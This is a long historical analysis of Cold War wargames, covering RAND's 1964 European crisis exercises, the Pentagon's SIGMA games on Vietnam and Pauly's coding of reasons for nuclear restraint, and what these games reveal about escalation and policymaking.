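Erik Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider are among the political scientists now using games for research. Pauly does so mainly because nobody has real data on how leaders would decide in a nuclear war. The surviving records also have advantages over opinion surveys, because the players were the kind of officials who would advise a president and they had to explain their choices to each other. Ludvik adds that censors tend to black out weapons' capabilities but leave the players' discussions alone, so historians can often read more of a game than of a real crisis.

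The standard objection is that players know nothing real is at stake. As one player put it, a loss in a game is "not for keeps". Ludvik accepts that decision-makers might act differently in reality, but thinks the games were realistic enough to support some conclusions. Pauly points out that players in a Pentagon basement worried about escalation even though nothing could escalate, apparently because they could imagine facing the same choice at work. This is a fair defense of games as evidence of how players would argue in a crisis. It is less convincing as a defense of games as evidence of their nerve, since no game can show whether a person would still be calm after several nights without sleep and with a family living near a target.

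The records also make it hard to tell who shaped a team's decisions. A research assistant at MIT noted that it would be no exaggeration to call Walt Rostow the Blue team in one game, because he had talked over everyone else. Without that note, a reader would mistake one man's foreign policy for a group's decision, and nobody knows how many other games needed one. Transcripts also usually leave out the speakers' names, so Pauly may know that Kaysen was in the room but can't tell which lines are his. This rules out the best test of resemblance, which would be to compare what a particular official said in a game with what the same official advised a year later over Cuba.

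Pauly would like someone to rerun the old games with the same scenarios to see whether they turn out the same way. But new players would know how the Cold War ended, and it would be hard to get them to play as if they didn't.

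## RAND's three European crisis exercises, reported in 1964

Schelling concluded from his games that escalation is hard to start. In three later exercises at RAND, American and Soviet teams escalated each time, although the scenarios assumed mutual vulnerability. Averch and Lavin, who reported on the exercises to the Air Force in August 1964, tried to work out how much of the escalation came from the design of the games and how much might happen in a real crisis.

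RAND's 1964 account of the exercises concentrates on method and leaves the substantive results for later reports. It explains why the teams escalated but doesn't record how each crisis ended or whether anyone used a nuclear weapon. A companion paper by Averch and Lavin (1965), *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises*, also draws on hand-played games and concerns "rapidly escalating nuclear crises". That suggests nuclear weapons were at least under discussion, but it is not evidence that a team used them.

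### Three attempts at a workable game

Jones designed the procedures for all three games, which took place in an imagined Europe of the late 1960s. He needed a format that people could fit around their jobs. Three or four organisers spent two to four weeks preparing each game and running Control, while the players came in for part of the day.

| Exercise | Playing time | Teams | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
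| North Flank | Two afternoons | Teams of five, with Blue playing the United States and Norway | Teams planned for about an hour, then presented their plans to each other |
| Central Front | Five mornings in one week | Each team had a captain responsible for getting a decision | Plans went to Control, which had a member sitting with each team |
| South Flank | Two weeks, with the teams meeting on alternate mornings | Blue had two political and two military players, while Red was undivided | Each team could respond to the other's latest plan |

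The North Flank design failed in several ways. An hour was too short for five people with different views to agree on a plan, and the nominal leaders didn't like to impose one. Each team also heard the other's plans before writing its next secret ones. The players had no proper way to conduct diplomacy, so the game drifted towards judging how well the military forces would perform.

For the Central Front game, Jones made the captains responsible for a single decision, which they usually reached by a vote. The Control member in the room recorded both the winning and losing arguments. Players objected when Control moved the calendar forward more than slightly and held them to their earlier plans, because a real government would have kept revising its plans as news came in. Nitze's plan for the Berlin games had the same weakness, since it also had teams write strategies for Control to play forward.

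In the South Flank game, the Blue President and Secretary of State sat apart from the Secretary of Defense and the Chief of Staff. The two pairs could exchange letters, which Control screened, or send one member each to a formal meeting with a Control member present. Averch and Lavin liked this design best, but it created problems inside Blue. The military pair learned about Red only from Control and the politicians, and the politicians couldn't get military information quickly. In their 1965 paper, Averch and Lavin reported that such divisions led to actions that did not match the decisions behind them. Political leaders also often failed to adapt their policies to the limits of military command.

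### Small steps or large jumps?

Blue had fewer forces than Red near each crisis, but the United States had publicly promised to defend the area. In the North Flank and Central Front games, Red changed borders by force or tried to change Berlin's legal status. In the South Flank game, Red exploited a quarrel between two smaller countries.

Blue's players cared little about the territory itself, but they thought that if they let the change stand, everybody would conclude that American power in Europe had declined. They would negotiate only after Red had restored the earlier situation, because they feared Red would use a ceasefire to consolidate its gains. They would have rejected even a Soviet offer to give everything back in return for talks, since Blue would then have recovered its position by Red's permission. Red, meanwhile, used the local fighting to frighten America's allies and wrote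 asking them to restrain Washington.

The Blue teams were most divided over how to escalate. Some players favoured "continuous" escalation, in which a government adds the smallest possible step to what it is already doing. They argued that this tests the adversary's intentions at a low level of violence. If the test fails, the government can still take another small step, so it keeps its options open and is less likely to miscalculate. They also argued that small steps change the adversary's stake in the crisis as little as possible and give it more chances to back down. Around this time, American officials were considering a similar policy, graduated pressure, for North Vietnam.

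Other players wanted "quantum" escalation, meaning large jumps in the level of violence. They argued that Red could predict each small step and match it, especially where it had more forces nearby. They thought a large jump would leave Red unable to calculate the risk of continuing.

Both arguments depended on how Red would react, which Blue didn't know. Small steps work if the adversary recognises them as a test and can respond without fighting, while large jumps work if they frighten the adversary more than they provoke it. The players ran out of time before they could explore this, or ask whether a government becomes more willing to escalate when it can predict its opponent's moves. The Central Front team never reached a consensus, and its members were still stating separate views at the critique.

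The Blue teams settled on a compromise of small steps at low levels of violence and, if these failed, large jumps at higher levels. This turned out badly, though it probably looked like a sensible way to get the benefits of both approaches.

### How the compromise failed

Averch and Lavin describe much the same sequence in all three games. To take an invented example, suppose that Red has occupied a strip of border territory:

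1. Blue flies in a battalion and demands a withdrawal. Red brings up a battalion of its own.
2. Blue adds aircraft, and Red does the same. After a few such exchanges, Blue decides that it faces a "tit-for-tat" opponent, one that answers each move with a roughly equal move.
3. Blue concludes that more pressure at this level would be useless.
4. It makes a large jump, perhaps by attacking the occupying force, without testing Red's intentions any further.

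Blue's mistake was in the third step. It had learned that Red would match small moves, but not what Red would do if it believed Blue was prepared to sacrifice a great deal. According to Averch and Lavin, Red was typically willing to settle for minimal political gains and seemed ready to withdraw once Blue's determination became evident. Small moves showed that determination poorly, so Blue applied too little pressure at first and too much later, when the crisis had become more dangerous.

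Red had good reasons to match Blue's moves. Blue was the side trying to change the situation on the ground, so Red could tell the world that it was doing the minimum and that Blue was the aggressor. Matching was also easy, because Red didn't have to predict what Blue would do next. Sometimes Red responded with less than Blue had done.

Matching an opponent's escalation can even end a crisis. Blue might have stopped if it had taken Red's matching as a sign that Red cared as much about the outcome as Blue did. But Blue was unwilling to accept a defeat in Europe, so Red's matching persuaded it to jump to a higher level of force. Red's rule of matching Blue looked cautious, but it then committed Red to far more violence than its modest aims could justify.

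### Why notes looked weak and strong signals looked dangerous

The teams could send each other formal notes or use a simulated hotline, but every message went through Control, which could refuse to deliver it. Ambassadors couldn't talk privately, and neither side could use an informal agent whose words it might later disown.

Teams that received a diplomatic note had little chance to ask what it meant. If the sender didn't also move troops, they tended to assume it had nothing stronger to offer. Sometimes they were right, which made the other notes harder to interpret. Teams viewed attempts to calm the crisis with the same suspicion, and a team that waited often lost options it wanted to keep.

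A team that only sent notes could seem weak, and backing up a note with force was the obvious remedy. Both teams tried to make their military actions precise and always sent an explanation with them. But the firmer the note and the more resolute the military move, the more willing to escalate the sender appeared. Teams had few ways to correct an impression of weakness or aggression.

The players added to the uncertainty themselves. They made general threats, warning that a local fight could lead to general war, but usually avoided ultimatums that named a particular action. They reasoned that an ultimatum would commit their own prestige to carrying out the threat and the other side's prestige to defying it. It would also invite a counter-threat and remove doubt about their response, and that doubt may itself deter an opponent.

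These arguments are reasonable, but together they left Red without a clear warning of the large jump that was coming. The advocates of quantum escalation wanted Red to be unable to calculate the risk. Blue could hardly blame all the misunderstanding that followed on Red or on Control's screening of the messages.

### Escalation despite mutual deterrence

Under what Averch and Lavin called stable mutual deterrence, neither side had a sensible reason to start a general war. The teams still escalated short of general war, as Red kept matching Blue's moves and Blue went on to larger ones.

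General war would be a disaster for both countries, so Red could doubt Blue's threats to risk it over a small change in Europe. Blue had to persuade Red that Blue was irrational enough to use means far out of proportion to its interests. The political pair in the South Flank game discussed this at length. Daniel Ellsberg, who took part in at least one of the exercises, had given a lecture about Hitler's diplomacy in 1959, titled "The Political Uses of Madness".

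Blue tried some apparently irrational moves, but Red tended to dismiss them as bluff. A larger move might have been more convincing, but it would have harmed Blue's own interests more. Averch and Lavin doubted that a democracy could easily pursue a deliberately irrational foreign policy, and they did not solve the problem of how to coerce a tit-for-tat opponent.

The games show that capable people can escalate a local conflict while knowing that neither side could win a general war. They don't show that this mutual vulnerability caused the escalation, because none of the games repeated the same crises without it. It may still have restrained the teams by keeping them from general war.

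### How much was the game's doing?

Averch and Lavin blamed the speed of escalation largely on the structure of the games. Players had few diplomatic options at each level of violence, and they couldn't explore what the other side needed for its prestige. Compressed game time made both problems worse. Averch and Lavin were less willing to blame the games' structure for how high the teams escalated. They thought both superpowers had so much prestige at stake in Europe that a real crisis there might escalate just as high, though more slowly.

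How fast the crisis escalated is hard to separate from how far it escalated, though, because Red was prepared to settle for little, and a slower crisis would have given Blue more time to find that out.

Control also influenced the games more directly by deciding what the smaller countries did. During the South Flank game, it told Blue that an important smaller country hadn't answered a note, and it told Red that the same country's loyalty was wavering. Red responded by indicating that it was willing to yield to Blue's terms. Control then changed the smaller country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. Averch and Lavin considered this legitimate, though it made the game somewhat less realistic. In at least one game, then, the organisers kept the crisis going when Red was ready to give way, much as the umpires at MIT had pushed reluctant players towards war in 1960.

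The Red teams are another weak point. They had few disputes over doctrine, partly because their task was simple and partly because they couldn't reproduce the values and interests of Soviet leaders. Averch and Lavin suggested using Soviet specialists in future. In the social scientists' game of the 1950s, where specialists played the Soviet Union, the team avoided sensationally aggressive moves. The scenarios differed too much for a fair test, but the comparison gives some reason to suspect that Red persisted because of who was playing it. Jones wrote for RAND in 1985 that a free-form game's usefulness depends critically on its players' knowledge and experience.

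Blue's players also differed from Schelling's, who were government officials. Most of the people Averch and Lavin thank for taking part were their RAND colleagues, including Olaf Helmer and Robert Levine. If senior officials are as cautious as Schelling believed, some might have hesitated before making Blue's large jumps.

Poor communication plausibly makes escalation worse, but RAND didn't test this by replaying a crisis with better channels. A more recent nuclear crisis exercise, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, offers some support. As communications deteriorated over several turns, participants found it increasingly hard to tell deliberate deception from technical failure. They tried social media and public addresses instead, which raised new doubts about credibility.

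*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to a controlled test. AI language models that could communicate went to war less often, and 27 of their 34 wars began with an attack by only one side, compared with about half of the wars in the baseline games. Communication may therefore do more to prevent wars in which both sides attack than wars in which only one does. The result is only weak evidence of how a government would read an ambiguous note, because language models are not officials.

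### The comparison with Cuba

Averch and Lavin judged that tit-for-tat was more common in the games than in real crises. They could find no historical case in which the Soviet Union had persisted as Red did. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union might have matched American pressure by putting pressure on Berlin. This was a real fear at the time, and according to the Wilson Center, the Kennedy administration suspected as soon as it discovered the missiles that they were meant to give Moscow new leverage over the city. Averch and Lavin thought such a response would have been out of proportion to Soviet aims and would have greatly increased the risk of nuclear war.

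Kennedy's strategy was close to the Blue teams' compromise. In the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), he said that the blockade meant "starting in a sense at a minimum place" and that, if it had failed, the government could have gradually stepped up the pressure to much more massive action. The government never had to test this, because the Soviets didn't match the blockade.

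The United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union in the Caribbean, whereas Blue was at a disadvantage in every game, so the Caribbean crisis does not show that small steps generally work or that the games were wrong. Averch and Lavin warned that Moscow might behave more like Red in a future crisis if it felt stronger locally and equal in nuclear forces.

They also contrasted the restricted messages in the games with the many channels open to real governments. The Cuban missile crisis supports this contrast only in part. Kennedy complained in the same interview that the two governments had been "so far out of contact", even though the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had sat in his office during the crisis. That meeting helped little because both men hid what they knew. Kennedy read Gromyko an earlier public warning about missiles in Cuba but withheld what American intelligence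 had found, and Gromyko didn't respond to the warning.

A different private channel proved much more useful, but Averch and Lavin couldn't have known about it in 1964. They wrote that the United States had given Moscow a choice between removing the missiles and a direct confrontation, apparently without offering a face-saving way out. They therefore doubted that the lack of face-saving offers in their games was necessarily a design flaw.

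President Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. His brother Robert conveyed the offer privately to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, count only nine American officials who knew of the deal at the time, and the survivors among them did not fully acknowledge it until 1989. The National Security Archive explains that NATO allies would have seen a public agreement as a concession to blackmail.

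Blue's players had the same fear, and the rules gave them no comparable way around it. The report was still right that a *public* concession might have been too damaging, and Khrushchev couldn't use a secret one to save face in public. But a private concession helped settle the crisis the report used for comparison, so its argument that the game's design need not explain the lack of such offers now looks much weaker.

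A private channel might not have been enough for Blue, either. Early in the South Flank game, Blue offered to use its influence with one of the smaller countries to get Red something Red wanted if Red would restrain the countries it had been helping, but Red escalated anyway.

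## The SIGMA games on Vietnam, 1964–65

While RAND's Blue players were debating whether to escalate in small steps or large jumps in games set in Europe, the Johnson administration was preparing to escalate in small steps against North Vietnam. The Pentagon tested this approach in the SIGMA series. The series included ten games about Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967, according to *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion with three historians. The two best-known games were played in April and September 1964, months before the United States began its sustained bombing of the North. In both games, North Vietnam kept fighting despite the simulated bombing.

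The communist government in Hanoi backed the Viet Cong, insurgents fighting the American-supported government in Saigon. Saigon's position had worsened since November 1963, when a coup ended in the murder of President Ngo Dinh Diem. After another coup in January 1964, American intelligence agencies gave South Vietnam at best an even chance of withstanding the insurgency over the next few weeks or months. American officials had little leverage over politics in Saigon, so they looked for a way to pressure Hanoi instead.

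### The theory of graduated pressure

Graduated pressure means coercing an adversary in small, rising steps, each meant to persuade it to give way before the next. Early in 1964 Walt Rostow, who headed the State Department's Policy Planning Council, argued that a credible threat to bomb North Vietnam's industry would make Hanoi order the Viet Cong to cut back. He wrote that Ho Chi Minh "has an industrial complex to protect". On 17 March President Johnson approved preparations that would let the military begin "graduated overt military pressure" at thirty days' notice.

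The theory relied on several things happening in order. A limited attack would hurt North Vietnam but leave most of its industry standing, so Hanoi would still have something to lose. Hanoi would take the attack as a sign of worse to come, weigh the threatened damage against what it hoped to gain in the South, and tell the Viet Cong to stop. The Viet Cong would obey, or would be too weak to continue without Hanoi's help.

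Mark Moyar, one of the Hoover panellists, traced this thinking mainly to Schelling. According to Moyar, civilians such as Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected Hanoi to respond rationally to a signal, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to hit North Vietnam as hard as possible from the start. RAND's Blue teams had split in a similar way. Schelling's Berlin games had already suggested that limited aims are very hard to convey through force.

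Specialists had doubts about Rostow's plan from the beginning. Robert Johnson, who worked for Rostow's own council, led a group of intelligence officers that reported on 19 March. They concluded that Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories and would escalate in response to American escalation. They also warned that the United States might find no graceful way to stop. Ford, in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, judges that the report had no impact. The Pentagon tested the same idea in a game less than three weeks after the report.

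### SIGMA I-64

SIGMA I-64 ran from 6 to 9 April 1964. According to the archive's summary of the Joint War Games Agency's report, it had three teams of about fifteen players and two moves. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played China. Most players were officers ranked between lieutenant colonel and brigadier general, or civilians of similar standing. They were to find out whether the United States could keep South Vietnam from collapsing by bombing the North. Some Blue players firmly believed that air power could win.

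Blue stepped up its air attacks. Red took heavy damage but sent more troops into the South, where Saigon's already bad position worsened. Red also did well in world opinion. In a situation paper dated 22 July 1964 on the game's calendar, Ho Chi Minh flew to New York in peasant dress and addressed the United Nations in fluent English. He showed the delegates photographs of women and children killed by American bombs. Some of the photographs were fake, but they shocked millions of people.

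By the end, Blue could only greatly expand the war against the North and risk bringing in China, as had happened in Korea, or start to de-escalate and lose credibility. The game ended before either option was played.

Senior officials came to the critique on the last day. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force Chief of Staff, furiously claimed that somebody had rigged the game. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, may also have attended. The planning papers filed with the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) include his acceptance of an invitation.

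Harold Ford, a CIA officer who took part, thought the game had been unrealistic in the opposite direction. He and a colleague wrote to John McCone, the CIA's director, that many people at the game had assumed far too easily that attacks on the North would weaken the Viet Cong or make Hanoi call them off. They argued that the insurgents drew most of their strength from within South Vietnam, so even cutting off Hanoi's support would not ensure victory. The United States would only be exercising its "great, but irrelevant, armed strength", they wrote, unless Saigon had a much better government.

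Ford also wrote the CIA's history *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, so the two fullest accounts of the game come from a man who opposed the policy it tested. Their details therefore call for some caution. The main result still seems reliable, because LeMay probably would not have been so angry if the bombing had worked in the game.

### SIGMA II-64 and the games of 1965

The September game belonged to the Joint Chiefs, although some later accounts say that RAND ran it. The CIA's history calls it the second of the Joint Chiefs' political-military games on the subject, and Ford describes it as a repeat of the April game with principals in place of working-level officials. The Joint Chiefs' own Joint War Games Agency ran SIGMA I-64, and its *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* confirms that it also ran a game in the summer of 1965.

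RAND had an indirect connection with the series. Its researchers interviewed about 145 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors and found a cohesive, highly motivated enemy. Jacquelyn Schneider, who chaired the Hoover panel, thinks these findings influenced the 1964 games, because the Red teams included officials who had commissioned the study or heard its results. The findings are unlikely to have influenced the April game. Mai Elliott, who has written a history of RAND's work in Southeast Asia, told the panel that RAND presented them in Washington only after the naval clashes in the Gulf of Tonkin that August.

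SIGMA II-64 had two teams, Blue and Red, made up of very senior officials. The players listed in A Horse of Peas' *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009) include Bundy, LeMay, McCone, Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance and General Earle Wheeler, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It is less clear who played on which side. According to Kempster's *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985), Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team and made it plain that he would not give in if he were in Hanoi's place. Schneider believes that John McNaughton of the Pentagon also played Red. Both may be right, but Kempster's account is unreliable on other points. Kempster dates the game to late summer and treats it as part of Robert Johnson's study, which was finished by March.

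On the game's calendar, the officer playing the American President committed a Marine expeditionary force to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and American aircraft struck North Vietnam on 2 April. The American team then looked constantly for signs that Hanoi was halting its offensive, but had found none by 15 April. Viet Cong activity had increased immediately, and the Pathet Lao, the communist forces in neighbouring Laos, had suddenly become active.

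The game ended in stalemate. Robert Myers, one of the CIA's players, concluded that bombing would have only a limited effect and that sending up to five American divisions would not materially change the situation. If the United States was also reluctant to use nuclear weapons, Myers wrote, there was "a grave question" of how it was supposed to win.

Much less is known about SIGMA I-65, and Schneider calls its successor, SIGMA II-65, the 1965 game. SIGMA II-65 went back to working-level players, from lieutenant colonel to major general, who played three moves between 26 and 30 July 1965. By then the United States had actually begun bombing and sent in troops. In the game the Viet Cong were largely succeeding, especially in the northern part of South Vietnam, and Blue proposed sending about 250,000 more men. These troops would protect American bases and hunt down Viet Cong units, but leave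 others to win over the rural population.

### How the pressure failed in play

Red's players chose to sacrifice Hanoi's factories rather than give up the insurgency, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Red had done something similar in the first SIGMA game, on Laos in 1962. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, quote that Red team as explaining that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", whereas Blue only seemed to want not to lose.

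Threatening to bomb North Vietnam's factories also offered little leverage. In November 1964 a panel of intelligence officers agreed that bombing could cripple the country's industry, but pointed out that this would have no crucial effect on daily life for most North Vietnamese, who lived in more or less self-sufficient villages.

H. R. McMaster, a retired general and another Hoover panellist, wrote in an article quoted by A Horse of Peas that Red responded to limited bombing by sending large numbers of regular soldiers into the Central Highlands of South Vietnam. He adds that experts on Southeast Asia played Hanoi. Their response is therefore better evidence than the persistence of the Red teams in RAND's European exercises, which had no comparable specialists.

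The games can't show whether bombing makes a population more determined, because the players in the Pentagon weren't being bombed. Elliott says the real bombing had this effect. Schneider and Ganz quote the director of a 1964 game, who thought North Vietnam could probably absorb any amount of punishment and keep up its pressure on the South. But the director was writing about raids that South Vietnam could carry out, so the remark is weak evidence about American bombing.

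Blue's steps didn't communicate what Blue intended. After the strikes of 2 April, Blue waited for a response, but more attacks followed. Red may have taken the limited bombing as a sign of weak resolve, or it may have understood the threat and thought South Vietnam was worth the damage. Clearer signals would help only in the first case. They might have helped in RAND's European exercises, but the SIGMA Red teams wanted all of South Vietnam, and it's doubtful that any signal attached to a small step would have changed their minds.

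The real war had the same ambiguity. Moyar argues that Hanoi read the small American reprisal after the Gulf of Tonkin clashes as weakness. McNamara later paused the bombing repeatedly in the hope of starting negotiations, but the pauses did not lead Hanoi to negotiate.

Blue's small steps, meant to keep its options open, also trapped it. Its bombing led Red to send troops, Red's troops led Blue to send its own, and each step put more American prestige at stake. By the end of SIGMA I-64, Blue could no longer stop without damaging its credibility, which had been a much smaller problem before the first raid. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, compared escalation to riding a tiger in October 1964, warning that the United States could not be sure of choosing where to get off.

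Moyar rightly objects that the SIGMA games mostly looked at graduated pressure, not the sudden heavy attack the Joint Chiefs wanted. The games therefore don't show that heavy bombing would have failed, and Schneider and Ganz go too far when they write that the games ruled out winning by strategic bombing alone. Moyar thinks the closest thing to a real test came in 1972, when Hanoi agreed to a peace after intense bombing. That comparison is less convincing, because by then the United States was looking for terms on which it could leave, and Hanoi could accept those terms much more easily than giving up the South.

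Schneider says American players in games about AI and cyber attacks are still drawn to finely adjusted escalation. Elliott says this approach appealed in the 1960s because a superpower found it hard to believe that such a small country would choose more punishment over backing down.

### Did the games predict the war?

The war broadly resembled the games. Sustained bombing began on 2 March 1965 and did not stop the insurgency. Hanoi sent whole divisions south, and American ground troops followed. According to Moyar, McNamara still hoped in 1965 that North Vietnam would limit its commitment if the United States limited its own, but intelligence late that year showed that North Vietnam was sending large numbers of troops into the South.

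More precise claims have also become popular, such as the Hoover Institution's statement that the games accurately predicted the dates when the bombing would start and the Marines would land at Da Nang. The Marine date is close. In the game, the player acting as President committed a Marine force on 26 February 1965, and the real Marines landed on 8 March. But the game date is for the decision to send Marines, not their landing, and the game's dates depended partly on how far Control moved the calendar between moves.

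The bombing date is less impressive. If the strikes of 2 April opened the campaign in SIGMA II-64, the game had it starting a month later than it really did. The timing was also not an independent forecast. According to Ford, participants in a White House meeting on 7 September 1964 had agreed that air attacks were inevitable and would probably have to begin "early in the new year". Officials who knew the government's plans played the government in the game that same month, so their dates could be expected to be close.

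The figure of 500,000 American troops is harder to trace. McMaster writes that "the game" ended after five years of fighting with that number in South Vietnam, but doesn't say which game. Jacob Ganz, who wrote a master's thesis on the series, told the Hoover audience that the games usually covered two to four months, so five years would be very unusual unless Control jumped far ahead at the end or somebody offered the figure as a projection during the critique. The numbers tied to particular games are smaller. Myers considered up to five divisions after SIGMA II-64, and Blue asked for 250,000 additional men in SIGMA II-65. Officials were also considering a large army outside the games. McNamara had told the President in May 1964 to expect at least seven divisions in Southeast Asia.

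Hoover also credits the games with foreseeing massive protests at home. The final report on SIGMA I-64 did say that the policy would need strong support from Congress and the public, but Ford and his CIA colleague complained that the game had seriously underestimated hostile opinion. Two years later, Control was still telling an American team that the public might matter more than its players had assumed. Robert Johnson's study, which was not a game, gave the clearest early warning of domestic trouble.

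Players feared that a larger war would bring massive Chinese intervention, as in Korea, but China never sent infantry to fight the Americans. The players raised this as a risk rather than a forecast, but people who list the dates the games got right tend to leave it out. Schneider told the Hoover audience not to judge a game by whether it predicted the future correctly. The stronger case for SIGMA is that the players identified why the policy might fail, and that Hanoi's leaders later behaved much as the Red team had.

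### Why the games changed so little

Several senior officials did not accept the results. LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to air power, and Bundy found their conclusion "too harsh". According to Schneider and Ganz, McNamara thought they overemphasised human emotions at the expense of rational calculations of damage.

LeMay's complaint had some merit, because the umpires decided how much harm the bombs did. But even if they underestimated the damage, Red's players decided that it wasn't a reason to quit. McNamara's objection is weaker. Graduated pressure was meant to change the minds of Hanoi's leaders, so a calculation that ignored how they felt about their cause would have left out the main question.

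The results also did not circulate well. A few weeks after SIGMA I-64, Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the United States was considering air attacks when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic", and apparently got no answer. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the President. Kempster reports that Robert Johnson believed the President probably did read them, but Kempster merges the game with Johnson's study, so it's unclear which results Johnson meant.

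Policymakers attended SIGMA II-64 themselves, though some only briefly, so poor circulation of its findings can't explain why it had little effect. McCone's former assistant said that McCone "hated all war games" and came to a single session out of snobbery, because he had heard that the other senior people would attend. Schneider and Ganz count McCone among those whose confidence in bombing fell because of the games, but his later advice suggests otherwise. In April 1965 he warned that ground troops would achieve little because the planned air attacks were too modest to force Hanoi to give in.

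Other players may have learned more. Schneider quotes a State Department official who advised in February 1965 that fear of more bombing was unlikely to make Hanoi give in. She thinks this official had played in 1964. That April, after the bombing had begun and the Marines had landed, a CIA memo cited earlier war games to argue that the enemy would persist.

Policymakers ignored similar warnings from other sources, so the format of the games was probably not the main problem. After the Viet Cong attacked an American airfield in November 1964, the President asked a group under William Bundy, McGeorge's brother, to work out how, not whether, to act against the North. The group's intelligence panel doubted that bombing would work. When the President met his advisers on 19 November, Rusk, McNamara and William Bundy did not mention those doubts. The administration later adopted something close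 to the group's "slow squeeze", a programme of graduated air strikes.

In fairness to the policymakers, the experts disagreed. An intelligence estimate of 9 October, written after both games, concluded that gradually increasing air attacks would probably make Hanoi temporarily suspend its military attacks in the South. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and turned out to be right.

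Schneider suspects that senior officials spent so much time on the games because the games helped keep the Joint Chiefs busy while the President put off a decision until after the November election. William Bundy later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed for stronger action. That fits Schneider's theory, but Bundy was describing the planning as a whole, and nobody has produced an order to use the games this way.

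SIGMA II-65 took place too late to have much chance of influencing the decision to send a large army to Vietnam. On 21 and 22 July 1965, Johnson held his main meetings on the question, and he announced the result on 28 July, the third day of the game. The organisers had planned a discussion of several hours with senior officials, but it was cut to thirty minutes. The game's director complained about this for three paragraphs in the final report.

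But even a President who believed the reports might have gone ahead. Moyar argues that Johnson expected a long and bloody war but thought leaving would be worse, because communism might then spread across much of Asia. The CIA's senior analysts had questioned this domino theory in June 1964, again without effect. McNaughton, by contrast, argued that the United States could accept losing as long as it got "bloodied" and the world could see that it had tried, like a good doctor with a dying patient. Someone who held this view could believe a game in which pressure failed and still favor applying pressure.

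Robert Johnson's group had run into the same difficulty. It could explain why bombing would fail but had no other plan for preventing a communist victory, and the officials who read its report were not prepared to accept a negotiated settlement that would probably end in that victory. SIGMA I-64 might have helped if the players had explored the consequences of de-escalation, but play stopped just as Blue reached that choice. The SIGMA games did not turn to negotiation until 1966 and 1967, when American troops were already fighting a large war in the South.

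## Nuclear restraint in twenty-six games, 1958–72

Blue was losing at the end of SIGMA I-64 but never used its nuclear arsenal, the largest in the world. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button* (Pauly, 2018) examines why players in such games held back, using the records of 26 American political-military games held between 1958 and 1972. Only some of the adversaries in these games had nuclear weapons.

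Pauly found that players generally decided against nuclear attacks. Schelling remembered much the same from his own games, so Pauly's evidence on players' reasons is more valuable than this finding, especially the evidence from games where the enemy could not retaliate.

Other scholars had looked for these reasons in historical cases and opinion surveys. Some of the surveys cast doubt on whether ordinary Americans regard nuclear weapons as off limits. But *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar Pauly gave on the subject, points out that the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

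### Counting the reasons

Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reason. He took the idea from the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who had looked for "taboo talk" in her work on the nuclear taboo, the proposed moral norm against using nuclear weapons. A game could count towards several reasons at once. Ludvik gives the totals from Pauly's tables:

| Reason | The thought behind it | Games that contained it | Games that contained only this reason |
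|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy might retaliate | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality | The weapons are unnecessary or wouldn't help | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | Others would condemn us | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | It would be wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | Others would feel freer to use them later | 1 | 0 |

Elsewhere in the same review, Ludvik puts the number of ethical references at two. The ranking is the same either way.

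Deterrence appeared in 12 of the 26 games, which is most of the games that had a clear reason. The third column adds up to 33. Six of those entries come from games with a single reason, and the other 27 come from games with at least two, so no more than 13 games had multiple reasons. At most 19 games therefore had a clear reason. In the other seven or more, the players may not have discussed nuclear weapons, or their remarks may have been too ambiguous to classify.

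Counting the games in which a reason came up also doesn't show how much the reason mattered. A colonel's passing remark about Soviet retaliation would count as much as an hour of argument that changed the team's mind.

Pauly wrote that the reasons could operate separately or together, which Ludvik takes to imply that each could be enough by itself to prevent nuclear use. Ludvik's main theoretical objection is that only deterrence and, in one game, practicality ever appeared alone (last column). Reputation, ethics and precedent might therefore matter only when players already have another reason for restraint.

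The players may have had reasons for restraint beyond the only one on record. If someone points out that the Soviets would retaliate and everybody agrees, nobody needs to bring up world opinion. The most useful games for separating these reasons are therefore those in which the enemy could not retaliate.

### Ludvik's doubts about the coding and the scenarios

Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable, though not necessarily wrong, and gives two examples.

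In EPSILON 72, participants reported that none of them, military or civilian, saw any real role for nuclear weapons in the limited action they faced. They were less sure about a larger war. Nobody would promise that the conflict wouldn't escalate after a nuclear strike, or that the United States would achieve any worthwhile political aim if it did. "We waltzed around this question", one of them said. Pauly coded the passage as deterrence, but Ludvik would have coded it as practicality as well.

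The organisers of DETEX tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and low-risk as they could. The players acting as American policymakers still couldn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Pauly coded this as ambiguous, but Ludvik thinks practicality is a plausible reading.

Changes like these could affect the ranking. If Pauly recoded both passages as Ludvik suggests, and neither game already counted towards practicality, practicality's total would rise from nine to eleven, one short of deterrence. The low ranking of ethics is more secure, since ethics would need five more games to match reputation. The games therefore support the claim that players rarely made moral arguments more strongly than the claim that fear of retaliation outweighed doubts about the weapons' usefulness.

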